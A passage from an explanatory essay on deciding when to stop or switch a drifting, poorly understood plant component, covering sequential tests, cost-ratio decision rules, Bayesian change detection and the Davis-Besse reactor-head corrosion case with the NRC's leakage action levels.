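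The solution is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. One way to build it is to use an imaginary bet, as the classifier-based tests of Hsu and Shekhar do. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the component's failure rate is at most 1%. The bettor's money doubles with each failed test and shrinks by about 1% with each pass. Gains and losses balance on average if the failure rate is exactly 1%, and the bettor tends to lose money if it is lower.

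Suppose the bettor plans to stop on reaching $20. If the claim is true, the game is fair or losing, so the average payout can't exceed $1 and the bettor can reach $20 at most 5% of the time. This holds however many tests are run and however often operators check the results. Operators can therefore reject the claim whenever the bettor reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true claim. To get the lower bound L, they run a separate bet against each possible failure rate. L is the lowest rate whose bettor has not yet reached $20.

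If the true failure rate is 2%, the bettor needs about 770 tests to reach $20, which is less than half a day's supply. If it is 1.2%, even bets tuned to that rate need about 16,000 tests, or eight days' supply. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that, for harmful shifts generally, the expected detection delay is longer when the rise in error is smaller.

Averaging errors over the whole monitoring period delays detection of a fault that begins late, because earlier good results offset the later bad ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since monitoring began to allow for data that keep changing, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests the average over all the time steps so far. If the component runs for 300 days at 0.5% and then jumps to 2%, its average since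 the start does not pass 1% for another 150 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's remedy is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of them rejects. This is close to Page's cumulative sum, with the logarithm of the bettor's money as the running total and the safety limit in place of the baseline. But the guarantee is now that the average run length is at least 1/δ tests, so with a δ of 5%, false alarms could come every 20 tests on average. For a guaranteed average of a year, the bettor has to reach $730,000 instead of $20. At a true rate of 2%, that takes about 3,450 tests, still under two days. Plant operators should choose this version, because without the new tests the monitor becomes slower with every month of good service.

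### Proof of harm or proof of safety

Both traditions compare an error with a tolerance. In the machine learning test, operators continue until the data show that the error is above the tolerance, whereas in navigation they continue only while they can show that it is below.

The difference matters when there is little data. On a day with 14 failures in 2,000 tests, the 95% lower and upper bounds on the failure rate are 0.42% and 1.09%, on either side of the 1% safety limit. The machine learning rule raises no alarm because the rate could be as low as 0.42%, while under the navigation rule the component should not be in control because the rate could be as high as 1.09%. After a week at 14 failures a day, the upper bound falls to 0.83% and the component can run under both rules.

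The gap between the bounds widens when there are fewer labels. A plant that stops collecting labels will never have another alarm under the machine learning rule, but will soon have to switch to its fallback under the navigation rule. That makes the navigation rule the better choice where errors can kill, and it gives operators a reason to pay for good tests. However, the plant will sometimes switch away from a healthy component merely because the evidence is weak. The machine learning rule suits systems where needless interruptions are the more common problem, which are the systems machine learning researchers have usually worked on.

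### Whether another decision would do better

Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, argue that an increase in risk, found by comparing the error with its old value, is the wrong test for whether to change a decision. Risk can rise while the current decision is still the best one available, and it can stay level while a better option appears.

Their example is a city divided into two police districts. If demand grows evenly everywhere, response times get worse, but the old boundary is still the best one and redrawing it would achieve nothing. If demand moves to one corner, a different boundary becomes better. Their method, RADAR, therefore estimates the optimality gap:

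gap = expected cost of the current decision − expected cost of the best available decision

RADAR raises an alarm when the original plan performs worse under current conditions than the best available plan by more than a set tolerance. Planners often don't record their priorities, such as how they weighed response time against officers' workload, so RADAR first infers them by finding the weights that would have made the original plan the best choice. It then splits recent data in half, using one half to find the best plan for current conditions and the other to compare that plan with the original. This prevents a plan from gaining an advantage because it happens to fit the first half. For continuous monitoring, RADAR repeats the procedure on a moving window of recent data.

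Zheng and colleagues report that RADAR separated harmful from harmless shifts more reliably than methods that ignore the decision. They tested it on synthetic problems, a partly synthetic capacity allocation task, and police-zone planning. The guarantees hold only for large samples. They also require that the analyst knows the form of the cost function and that the original decision was optimal, which are strong assumptions for an opaque controller.

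Operators could use the idea to compare the component with its fallback. Suppose a heatwave raises the component's failure rate to 1.1% and the fallback's to 1.4%. Switching would make matters worse, so the gap is zero. But 1.1% is still over the safety limit, and the right response may be to shut the process down until the weather cools. RADAR can identify that response only if its options include a shutdown with a realistic cost. Once a limit is in place, the comparison is a useful second test because it helps operators choose what to do, but a small gap is not evidence that the plant is safe.

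### Monitoring with few labels

All of these methods require known correct answers. Reference tests include them, but cases from a plant's operation usually don't, and an engineer may need an hour to work out what the right valve setting would have been. Other methods estimate error without correct answers, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold during unexplained drift.

*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) examines how to use a limited supply of labels. Every input can be observed without labels, so operators could use a shift in the inputs to decide when labels are worth collecting. The shift can't justify an alarm by itself. Cao applied a model that predicts income in California to Washington DC and South Dakota, where the average inputs differed from California's by similar amounts. The error fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington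 DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

Cao's rule therefore uses the inputs only to switch on intensive labelling, and raises an alarm only on the labels themselves. The comparison is with rules that choose which cases to label from past labels alone. For these, when alarms must be rare and labels are scarce, the worst-case delay is at least roughly

delay ≈ ln(A)/h + 1/b

A sets how rare false alarms must be, h is the average evidence from one label after the change, and b is the share of cases that operators label in normal times. The second term is the wait for the next label. If operators label one case in every 100, a fault that begins just after a label goes unseen for the next 99 cases. A shift in the inputs can end this wait early, and Cao's rule removes the second term in a simple model with bell-curve inputs. No rule can avoid the wait if the fault leaves the inputs unchanged,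 so Cao adds a hybrid rule that reserves part of the labeling budget for cases chosen using past results.

In experiments on synthetic data and two tasks from American census data, delay grew for the label-only rules as the budget shrank but stayed nearly flat for the input-triggered rule. However, when the inputs shifted harmlessly, the input-triggered rule requested almost every label. Cao is the sole author and discloses that large language models helped develop the proofs, so the theorems deserve an independent check.

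Under the formula, the wait adds little to the delay when the drop is small. Suppose engineers at the plant label 1% of its 1,100 daily decisions and accept about one false alarm a year. If the failure rate rises to 2%, the evidence term is about 3,300 decisions and the wait adds only 100. If the rate jumps to 20%, about 30 labels are enough and the wait makes up most of the delay. Watching the inputs therefore helps mainly with large, sudden failures.

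The budget in this analysis also applies only while the system is healthy. After a change, the rules may require every label, which at the plant means 3,300 reviews in three days. If the engineers are limited to 11 reviews a day even then, they need about 300 days to collect the same evidence.

### Faults that stay below the limit

The 1% limit rests on the assumption that the plant's safeguards stop all but one in 4 million wrong settings, whatever kind of error the component makes. That figure comes from errors already seen. If the rise in the failure rate to 0.7% is unexplained, nobody knows whether the safeguards will stop the new failures as reliably.

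Suppose the extra failures all occur during start-up, when some safeguards are switched off and one wrong setting in 100,000 causes an accident. The extra 0.2% amounts to about 800 wrong settings a year, which raises the expected accident rate to about one in 120 years. That is eight times the agreed risk, even though the failure rate is well below the limit. Operators can guard against this by weighting start-up failures more heavily in the loss, but only if they know that these are the dangerous ones. This is less of a problem for pilots, because a 60-metre position error brings the aircraft equally close to a hillside whatever caused it.

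A fault can also grow while it is still small, as corrosion did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant while a measured leak stayed beneath its limit. To allow for growth, operators have to place the alarm threshold below the safety limit:

alarm threshold = safety limit − growth per day × (days to detect + days to act)

If a worn valve adds 0.02 percentage points a day, and detecting the problem and switching to the fallback takes ten days, the threshold should be 0.8%. If the fault adds 0.2 points a day, the formula gives a threshold below zero, so no alarm at the existing testing rate will come in time.

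The growth rate depends on the cause, so operators who cannot explain the drift have no growth rate to put into the formula. They know that 0.7% is tolerable today, but not how soon it will reach 1%.

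## Weighing the cost of waiting against the cost of stopping

Operators have to decide whether to keep the component running before they know how fast a fault will grow. On the third view, they should estimate how likely a real fault is, how much harm it would do if the component kept running, and how much harm an unnecessary stop would do. They should then choose the option with the lower expected harm.

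Girshick and Rubin (1952), in *A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model*, derived a policy for when to stop and repair a machine, assuming its owner knows the income from production and the chances of moving between working and repair states. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Remarks on Bayesian Control Charts*, restate the policy as a rule to stop and repair when the probability that the process has gone bad exceeds a set limit, and otherwise to continue.

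The case for this view is that every threshold already reflects a judgement about the consequences of waiting and stopping, even if nobody has written it down. Shewhart chose three standard deviations because that limit had proved economical in making telephone parts. The plant's 1% safety limit exists because somebody decided that one accident in 1,000 years was acceptable. If the fallback were free and worked as well as the component, operators would have no reason to wait for 20 failures before switching. If switching meant cutting power to a hospital, they would want more evidence. The right number of failures also depends on how often faults occur, because a threshold that mostly catches real faults when they happen every month will mostly produce false alarms when they happen once a decade.

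### The cost-ratio rule

Let P be the probability that there is a real fault, C the cost of a needless intervention, and L the cost of leaving a real fault running, over and above what a justified intervention would have cost. Intervening is a mistake only if there is no fault, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C. Carrying on is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is P × L. Operators should intervene when P × L is the larger, which rearranges to

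P > C/(C + L)

If stopping a sound system is as bad as leaving a faulty one running, operators should intervene when a fault is more likely than not. If leaving a fault running is 50 times as bad, they should intervene when the probability of a fault reaches about 2%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so operators don't need to know the exact size of either.

Other fields use the same rule. *Predictability and economic value* traces the weather forecasters' version to Ångström in 1922. A road crew pays C to grit the road whether or not ice forms and loses L if ice forms on an untreated road, so it should grit when the probability of ice, P, is above C/L. The formula looks different only because L here includes the cost of gritting.

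In medicine, a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the plant's rule with B in place of L and H in place of C. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, report that clinicians have made little use of the rule because its thresholds seemed implausibly far from the ones doctors apply in practice. They think this is partly because the rule has been misapplied. Doctors who define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent count that outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. A plant would make the same mistake if it defined a fault as "a drop that causes accidents" and then multiplied L by the chance of an accident.

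### What 20 failures in a day should change

On the three-deviation chart, 20 or more failures in a day raise the alarm. A day like that is about 22 times as likely after the drop to 0.7% as before it. If operators put the chance of a drop at 1% that morning, the odds were 1 to 99. The alarm raises the odds to 22 to 99, a probability of about 18%.

Real drops are so rare that more than four in five such alarms are false, even though the chart gives a healthy component only one false alarm in 297 days. With L at 50 times C, operators should still intervene, because the 18% chance that the alarm is real is far above the 2% the rule requires. With L at twice C, the rule requires 33%, so they should investigate instead.

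The answer depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Chance of a drop before the alarm | Chance after it | Intervene if L is 50 times C? | Intervene if L is twice C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | No | No |
| 0.1% | 2.2% | Yes, barely | No |
| 1% | 18% | Yes | No |
| 5% | 54% | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 71% | Yes | Yes |

These figures are based only on the fact that the alarm sounded. Operators who know that the count was exactly 20 should multiply the odds by 16 instead, which gives 14%.

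Investigating also has a cost. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), the physicians Pauker and Kassirer account for the cost of testing by setting two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower one, treat immediately above the upper one, and order a test in between. Suppose that investigating at the plant costs a twentieth of C, always settles whether the drop is real, and adds a tenth of L through delay if it is. With an 18% chance that the drop is real and L at twice C, the expected cost is 0.09C for investigating, 0.36C for carrying on and 0.82C for intervening. At another plant where L is 50 times C, the same alarm would slightly favor intervening immediately, because investigating would cost 0.95C and intervening would still cost 0.82C.

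An alarm is worth having only if it can change the decision. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR notes that a forecast is most valuable to a user whose cost ratio equals the normal frequency of the event. If L were 200 times C, the plant's threshold for switching to the fallback would be a probability of 0.5%, so operators who started the day at 1% should have switched before any alarm.

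Frequent needless interventions can also change how people respond. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate q, the share of warnings that people obey, which makes the cost after a warning q × C + (1 − q) × P × L. If q is fixed, the best threshold is still the cost ratio. If people start to ignore warnings because so many are false, the best threshold is higher, since each false alarm reduces the value of later warnings.

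### Updating the probability every day

Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, extended the bet to operators who get new evidence every day. Let p be yesterday's probability that the drop has happened, and ρ the chance that it happens on any given day. Before looking at today's count, operators allow for a new fault:

p′ = p + (1 − p) × ρ

They then work out r, how many times likelier today's count is after the drop than before it, and apply Bayes' rule:

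p(today) = p′ × r/(p′ × r + 1 − p′)

The next table applies this to the same week of counts used earlier for the cumulative sum. It starts from 1% and assumes an average of one drop a year, so ρ is 1/365.

| Day | Failures | r | Chance of a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.7 | 1% |
| 2 | 15 | 2.9 | 3% |
| 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 4 | 9 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 5 | 17 | 5.6 | 12% |
| 6 | 14 | 2.0 | 23% |
| 7 | 18 | 7.9 | 70% |

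A 2% threshold triggers an alarm on day 2, and a 33% threshold on day 7. The cost-ratio rule assumes that operators can only act now, but operators who will have 2,000 more results tomorrow can wait a day. Shiryaev's problem accounts for this option by assigning one penalty to a false alarm and another to each day of delay.

The best policy is then to stop when p reaches a fixed threshold. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) sketches the reasons. Since p contains all the information in the past counts that bears on the future, and a new fault is equally likely every day, the same p always calls for the same decision. The expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C, a straight line that falls to zero when a fault is certain. The expected cost of waiting is one day's likely loss plus whatever follows under the best policy, and this forms a concave curve, one that bows upwards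 in the middle. The curve starts below the line at p = 0, because there is no reason to stop a healthy component, and ends above it at p = 1. A concave curve that does this crosses the line only once, and the threshold is the value of p where they cross.

Finding that point takes some computing, but it is at most C/(C + ℓ), where ℓ is the loss from running one more day with a fault. Above that level, the expected loss from running another day exceeds the expected loss from stopping.

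Operators who don't want to assign a numerical penalty to a false alarm can limit its probability instead. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that sounding the alarm when the probability of a change reaches 1 − α keeps the chance of a false alarm to at most α. With a threshold of 90%, the chance that nothing has changed when the alarm sounds is at most 10%. The same review notes that Shiryaev's rule remains nearly optimal for many other patterns of faults when α is very small.

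The proof doesn't cover every inspection scheme. Girshick and Rubin also claimed that a similar rule was best when the owner inspects only some of the items, but Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi point out that Taylor disproved this with a counterexample in 1965. Several later papers cited Taylor as support for the general claim. Two experts also defended it when Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi raised the problem with them. One argued that the probability of a fault contains all the information an optimal decision needs, and the other said the result was too well known to need a proof. Even if the first expert is right, a single fixed threshold on that probability may not be the best way to use the information. A plant that runs the same 2,000 tests every day is close to the case Shiryaev solved, but it would no longer be if its staff tested more often when they suspected a fault.

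### Pricing the whole monitoring scheme

An economic design of a control chart applies the same reasoning to the choice of chart. Engineers write down the average yearly cost of monitoring and look for the settings that minimise it. If the cost of the tests themselves is fixed, the yearly cost is

false alarms per year × C + faults per year × days of delay × ℓ

With the cumulative sum's threshold at 10, the plant has about 2.1 false alarms a year and takes 5.5 days to catch the drop. At 12, it has 1.1 false alarms a year and takes 6.4 days. If there is one real drop a year, the lower threshold is better only when a day of running with the fault is worse than about 1.2 needless interventions. If there is one drop in ten years, a day has to be worse than about 12 needless interventions. This calculation can recommend an alarm every other day if needless interventions are given little enough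 weight, so some designs also require a minimum average run length.

Full versions need many more inputs. *Economic models and process quality control* (1986) presents one with nine cost parameters and a simpler one with five inputs, and predicts that practitioners will accept the simpler one more readily. *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997) found that none of the analytical approaches had become widely used.

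Recent experiments support the idea that the best policy depends on the costs. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) assigned a cost to each wrong prediction, retraining, alert and return to an older model. Contrary to their prediction, a policy able to choose among the three responses did not always do at least as well as simpler ones. Frequent retraining did best when the cost of retraining was low. When that cost was higher, the new policy beat retraining at every detected drift, periodic retraining and doing nothing on four of 13 data streams, each time only within a limited range of costs. Every error in these experiments had the same cost, so the results can't show how the policies would compare if one error in a million destroyed a plant.

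Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, asked whether acting on a robot's alarms saves anything. They saved simulated robots partway through handling tasks, restarted them from the same state with different responses, and compared the results. For a monitor that stops the robot and resets the task, the highest false alarm rate worth paying for is

(failures per success) × (cost saved by stopping detected failures early)/(extra cost of a false alarm)

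In one of the main test conditions, the robot failed 66 of 481 tasks. Yet even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be better than never intervening only if it raised false alarms on no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts, depending on the condition. Real monitors passed 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of accuracy and timing, but showed no saving in any of 15 comparisons with never intervening. In these tests, a failed attempt wasted only the time left before a cutoff. If a failure could injure someone, the same formula would justify far more false alarms.

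### When nobody knows the fault rate or the loss

These calculations need numbers that the operators of an opaque system may not have. *On robust stopping times for detecting changes in distribution* (2018) objects that the fault rate in Shiryaev's rule is "hardly known in practice". After two years of service without a drop, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 drops a year, at 95% confidence, and a software update makes even that record a doubtful guide to the current rate.

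For a drop of this size, a bad guess does limited damage. A typical day at the higher rate doubles the odds, so operators who guess a fault rate ten times too low lose only about three days. They can also do without the rate. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* shows that as the assumed fault rate approaches zero, Shiryaev's rule turns into one that needs no fault rate at all, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure:

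R(today) = (1 + R(yesterday)) × r

Like Page's cumulative sum, this method has strong guarantees for the worst possible timing of a fault, so operators don't need to know the fault rate. They still have to choose how often to accept a false alarm. That choice depends on C and L, and the loss is still unknown.

The loss is harder to deal with. Suppose an accident costs $1 billion and the drop to 0.7% would otherwise continue for a year. If the extra failures are ordinary, they add $200,000 to the expected cost of accidents. If they all happen during start-up with some safeguards off, as in the earlier example, they add $8 million. If L could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 80 times C, the threshold could be anywhere from 33% to 1.2%, and an 18% chance of a fault would fall within that range.

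Rare catastrophes make this comparison harder. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the drift is the first sign of a $10 billion disaster adds $10 million to the expected loss, more than everything else combined. A 1 in 100,000 chance adds only $100,000. The decision could depend on which estimate is right, but no experiment the plant can afford would distinguish between them.

Operators can work with ranges instead of single values. If every plausible combination of estimates favours the same action, they can take it without settling which is correct. If the chance of a real problem is 18% and the loss from missing it is 2 to 80 times the cost of a needless intervention, waiting is better at the low end of the range and intervening is better at the high end. Cutting the cost of a needless intervention to a tenth raises the range to between 20 and 800, and intervention is then right throughout. Reducing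 the cost of stopping may therefore help more than estimating the loss better.

The people who supply the estimates may also gain from keeping the system running. At 18%, an owner who wants to carry on need only claim that L is four times C. *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (2021) considers a similar conflict, in which a manufacturer and a regulator want different starting probabilities, and proposes to "let the data decide". That is reasonable when data are plentiful, but reference tests measure how often the component fails, not the loss from an accident that has never happened.

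Making operators state the tradeoff their threshold implies is more useful. Operators who start from a 1% chance of a drop and intervene at 20 failures but not at 19 are acting as if leaving a real fault running were only six to nine times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. If they start from 0.1%, the implied ratio is between 64 and 90. An outsider can't tell from the threshold alone which starting probability they believe, but can ask them to commit to one and defend the resulting ratio. This doesn't establish the correct ratio, but it makes it harder for operators to hide one chosen for convenience.

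None of these replies helps much once the drift is confirmed. After a month at 14 failures a day, P is practically 1 and the cost-ratio rule is no longer useful, because the drop is real and the open question is whether it is dangerous. Suppose running on the fallback costs $1 million a year and brings the risk back to normal. Switching is worth the money if the chance that the extra failures are the dangerous start-up kind is above about 10%. Engineers can estimate that chance if they can sort the failures by type. If the failures follow no pattern anyone recognises, more tests will measure the 0.7% more precisely without showing whether the chance of danger is 1% or 30%.

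## Treating unexplained change as unsafe until it is explained

After a month at 14 failures a day, the operators know the failure rate but not its cause. On the fourth view, not knowing the cause is itself a reason to act. Operators should treat a confirmed change, however small, as unsafe until someone can explain it, and anyone who wants to keep the component running has to show that it is safe.

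### Why an unexplained change casts doubt on the limit

The 1% limit assumes that the plant's safeguards stop new kinds of error as reliably as the old ones, and an unexplained change gives operators a reason to doubt this. If the component fails 0.7% of its tests and nobody can find out why, something the engineers left out of their calculation is affecting it. A failure rate below 1% then gives operators little assurance, because the limit was based on an incomplete understanding of the plant.

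The navigation rule doesn't cover this. It requires operators to show that the error is below the limit, and a week of tests is enough to show that for a component at 0.7%. On the fourth view, they must also show that the limit still applies.

How far one unexplained change should lower the operators' trust in the limit depends on how often such changes occur in plants that people understand. Suppose the operators start the year 99% sure that they understand the plant. Suppose also that a change still unexplained after a month of searching turns up in one year out of 50 if they are right, and every other year if they are wrong. By Bayes' rule, one such change raises the chance that they have misunderstood the plant from 1% to about 20%. But if well-understood plants produce such a change in one year out of four, the chance rises only to 2%. Much of the disagreement about this view is over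 that frequency.

A small symptom can also come from a large fault. Kupperman, Sheen and colleagues (2004), in *Barrier Integrity Research Program*, calculated how long a crack in a reactor's pipes must be to leak a given amount of water. In stainless steel, a leak of 1 gallon (3.8 litres) a minute could come from a crack between 2.6 and 46 cm long, depending on the pipe's size and load. For a given load, crack length grows only with about the fourth root of the leak rate, so a leak half as large can come from a crack more than four-fifths as long. Engineers who measure the leak therefore learn little about how close the pipe is to breaking.

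If operators may keep running a system until someone proves it is dangerous, the least understood systems will tend to run longest, because danger is hardest to prove in them. Requiring operators to justify continued running removes that advantage. It also gives the owner, who has the data and employs the engineers, a reason to pay for an investigation into the cause of the change.

### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

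In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel head of the reactor while the measured leak stayed under its limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up a task force to find out why nobody had prevented it. In its report, *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the task force criticised both the NRC and FirstEnergy, which ran the plant.

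The water in this type of reactor is under nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure and contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The top of the vessel is a carbon steel head 6.63 inches (17 cm) thick, lined on the inside with thin stainless steel. Sixty-nine nozzles pass through the head, most of them for control rods.

The plant's licence allowed leaks from unidentified sources of up to 1 gallon a minute. It allowed no leakage through the wall of the cooling system, which includes the nozzles, and FirstEnergy had to shut the plant down if anyone identified such a leak. In practice, a leak from a cracked nozzle fell under the looser limit until someone traced it.

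For years the unidentified leak was rarely above 0.2 gallons a minute. In the last four months of 1998 it rose about tenfold, and in April 1999 it passed FirstEnergy's own threshold of 0.75. The staff attributed the rise to a change they had made to the pipework of some relief valves in October 1998. After the change, any water seeping through the valves escaped into the building around the reactor and counted as unidentified. They reversed the change in May 1999 and the leak fell below 0.3, but that was still three to five times the average for 1995 to 1998, and nobody vigorously pursued the cause of the remaining increase.

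There were other signs:

| Sign | What the staff did |
|---|---|
| Boric acid coated the air coolers in the reactor building | Cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001 |
| Rust and boric acid clogged the filters of the radiation monitors, which went out of service hundreds of times between 1998 and 2002 | Moved the sampling points, installed extra air filters, and persuaded the NRC to relax a rule that could force a shutdown when monitors failed |
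| Deposits on the reactor head grew between 1996 and 2000 and turned red-brown | Removed what they could reach and put the rest down to old leaks |

The engineer in charge of the air coolers told the task force that he began the paperwork for the next cleaning as soon as the last one ended. The staff blamed the deposits on flanges above the head that had leaked before, and believed that dry boric acid would not corrode hot steel. But they found no flange leaks in 1996 and only minor ones in 1998, while the deposits kept growing. They attributed the deposits' colour to age, but it came from rusting steel.

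The discovery came from a search for cracked nozzles. In spring 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant found cracks running around several nozzles, which could make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its next refuelling, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until 16 February 2002. Workers then found cracks in several nozzles and machined away the lower part of nozzle 3 to repair it. As they withdrew the machine, the nozzle tipped to one side, although more than six inches of steel should have held it in place.

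On 5 March they found that the steel beside it had corroded away. FirstEnergy's account to the NRC, *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (Bergendahl, 2002), describes a cavity 6.6 inches long and 4 to 5 inches across at its widest. The cavity went right through the carbon steel, leaving only the lining, about 0.3 inches (8 mm) thick at that point, to hold in the reactor's pressure, which was not its purpose. The corrosion had probably gone on for several years.

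Kupperman and colleagues explain how such a small leak could do this. About 45% of the escaping water flashes to steam, and heat from the metal has to boil off the rest. A leak of 0.01 gallons a minute cools the surface by about 55°C, but it stays hot enough to keep dry. At 0.1 gallons a minute, the metal can't supply enough heat and a pool of acid forms. Concentrated acid can corrode damp, hot steel at 15 cm a year, fast enough to get through the head in little more than a year. Leaks therefore become dangerous somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1 gallons a minute, which is at most a tenth of the limit and probably too little for the usual monitors to measure.

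The limit was reasonable for its intended purpose. Kupperman and colleagues found that, for most pipes, 1 gallon a minute leaves a significant margin before a break. It might leave none for a nozzle, which could leak less than that even when about to fail. Halving the limit would still not have revealed the leak at Davis-Besse.

The NRC's decision to let the plant run until February had the same weakness. Its staff had judged that a cracked nozzle was very unlikely to break off in that time. The agency maintains in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the cracks matched its assumptions and confirmed the decision, leaving aside the corrosion that its staff didn't know about. The analysis may well have been right about cracks, but the acid had meanwhile removed the steel that the head needed for its strength.

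The plant had other protection. The NRC estimates that a burst lining would have opened a hole of about 100 square inches, a twentieth of the largest break the emergency cooling was designed to handle. Even so, the agency would have ordered a shutdown if it had known about the corrosion, because the head had lost its safety margin.

### Three alarms below the limit

The task force wanted the regulator to respond long before a leak reached 1 gallon a minute. One of the NRC's *Consolidated Recommendations* called for action levels that would increase the agency's involvement as an unidentified leak grew. The agency adopted three such levels in *Change Notice 05-003* (January 2005). Once a month, the inspector at each plant calculates the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of the previous three months' leak rates, then compares each new reading with them during the following month.

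This is a control chart. The highest level uses Shewhart's three-deviation limit, and the lowest is a longer version of the run of seven he recommended in 1941. The next table gives the triggers, the false alarm rates if readings are independent and follow a bell curve, and the responses in a later version of the instructions, the NRC's *Plant Status* (2010).

| Level | Trigger | Average readings between false alarms | What the inspector does |
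|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nine readings in a row above μ | 1,022 | Keeps monitoring and checks whether the operator is paying more attention to other measurements |
| II | Two of three consecutive readings above μ + 2σ | 1,021 | Looks for signs of a leak in humidity, airborne radioactivity and water chemistry; if there are any, reviews the plan for finding the source; talks to a regional manager |
| III | One reading above μ + 3σ | 741 | Makes sure that a regional director knows; if the rise continues for 24 hours and other data confirm a leak, raises it with the plant's managers |

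The figure for Level I is the average wait for nine heads in a row from a fair coin, since half of all readings fall above the mean. Let W(n) be the average wait for n heads in a row. A player first needs n − 1 heads and then one more toss, and half the time that toss is a tail and the player has to start again. So

W(n) = W(n − 1) + 1 + W(n)/2

which rearranges to W(n) = 2 × W(n − 1) + 2. The wait for a single head is two tosses, and the formula then gives 6, 14, 30 and so on up to 1,022 for nine.

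Level III has the same false alarm rate as the upper three-deviation limit on any bell curve. For Level II, the chance p that a reading exceeds μ + 2σ is 2.28%. The average wait for two such readings within three is

(1/p + 2 − p)/(p × (2 − p)) ≈ 1,021

Under these assumptions, a sound plant with daily readings would set off at least one of the levels roughly every ten or eleven months. Real plants will probably have more false alarms, because the same valves seep from one day to the next, so successive readings resemble each other. If each reading has a 70% chance of falling on the same side of the mean as the one before, the average wait for nine in a row above the mean drops from 1,022 readings to about 112.

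The choice of reading also affects how often false alarms occur. In 2005, the NRC told inspectors at plants with several readings a day to use the highest, which makes noise more likely to trigger an alarm. With three independent readings a day, a false alarm at Level III would occur about every 247 days instead of every 741. By 2010, the agency had switched to the daily average.

None of the three levels requires a shutdown. If a leak keeps growing for 72 hours after Level III, other data confirm it and the operator has not acted promptly, the regional office alerts specialists at headquarters. The NRC had seen what an unexplained leak could conceal, but it still chose to increase scrutiny in stages while the reactor ran. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group (2007), an industry body, also gave the NRC its own set of leakage action levels and response guidelines, dated September 2006.

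Some plants go further. Kupperman and colleagues describe one where the unidentified leak rose from 0.1 to 0.3 gallons a minute over four days. This was well below the limit, but the plant's procedures called for a shutdown to find the source. The staff first suspected a fitting, but it was sound, and they then found a crack in a weld above the reactor head. If they had trusted their first explanation and kept the plant running, they would have left the crack in service.

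The rise at Davis-Besse in late 1998 would almost certainly have set off all three levels. They would have been less likely to catch a leak in the months after the repair, because the three-month baseline would by then have included the high spring readings, and 0.3 gallons a minute would have looked like an improvement.

### Cases that people pick in hindsight

People know about Davis-Besse because the small signs turned out to matter, as did the damaged seals on flights before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. No task force investigates a plant whose air coolers clog for a year but whose reactor head proves to be sound. A list of disasters therefore can't show what share of all unexplained changes are serious, which people need to know to judge a rule of stopping for every one. If missing a serious fault is 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly, stopping is worthwhile when more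 than about one unexplained change in 50 is serious. Davis-Besse doesn't show whether the share is that high, because the case is compatible with a share of one in three or one in 1,000.

Kupperman and colleagues' database is the nearest thing to a count, covering more than 400 leaks at American reactors since 1970. Over 40% of them involved cracks, and another 18% came from valves, other than at welds. However, nearly every entry is a leak that somebody found and reported, so the database leaves out rises that faded before anyone traced them. More than half of the leaks were found because someone saw a drip or a deposit, not because a monitor reading changed. Cracks therefore probably cause less than 40% of unexplained rises, and cracks close to breaking cause a smaller share still.

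The NRC's action levels could supply a better figure for how often an unexplained rise in leakage is harmless. Inspectors applying them to daily readings at 60 reactors should expect about 70 alarms a year from chance alone, even if the readings are independent. Recording the cause of each alarm over 20 years would provide the figure. It would provide little evidence about neural networks, which fail in different ways, but operators of AI components could keep the same kind of record from the first day.

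Some of the warnings at Davis-Besse could have been recognized at the time. Although the NRC has called the damage unforeseen, its own task force found that the agency and the industry had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and concluded that inspections would catch it in time. A 1995 industry guidebook listed clogged air coolers among the signs of a very small leak. The plant also had its own warnings. In 1992 its staff left a leaking joint for a year because they expected negligible corrosion, and then found more than an inch of metal missing. In 1998, acid from another leak they had decided to tolerate corroded the nuts on a valve. The belief that such leaks were harmless had therefore proved wrong twice in the same building by 2000, when the staff again restarted the reactor with acid deposits on its head.

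### What counts as an explanation

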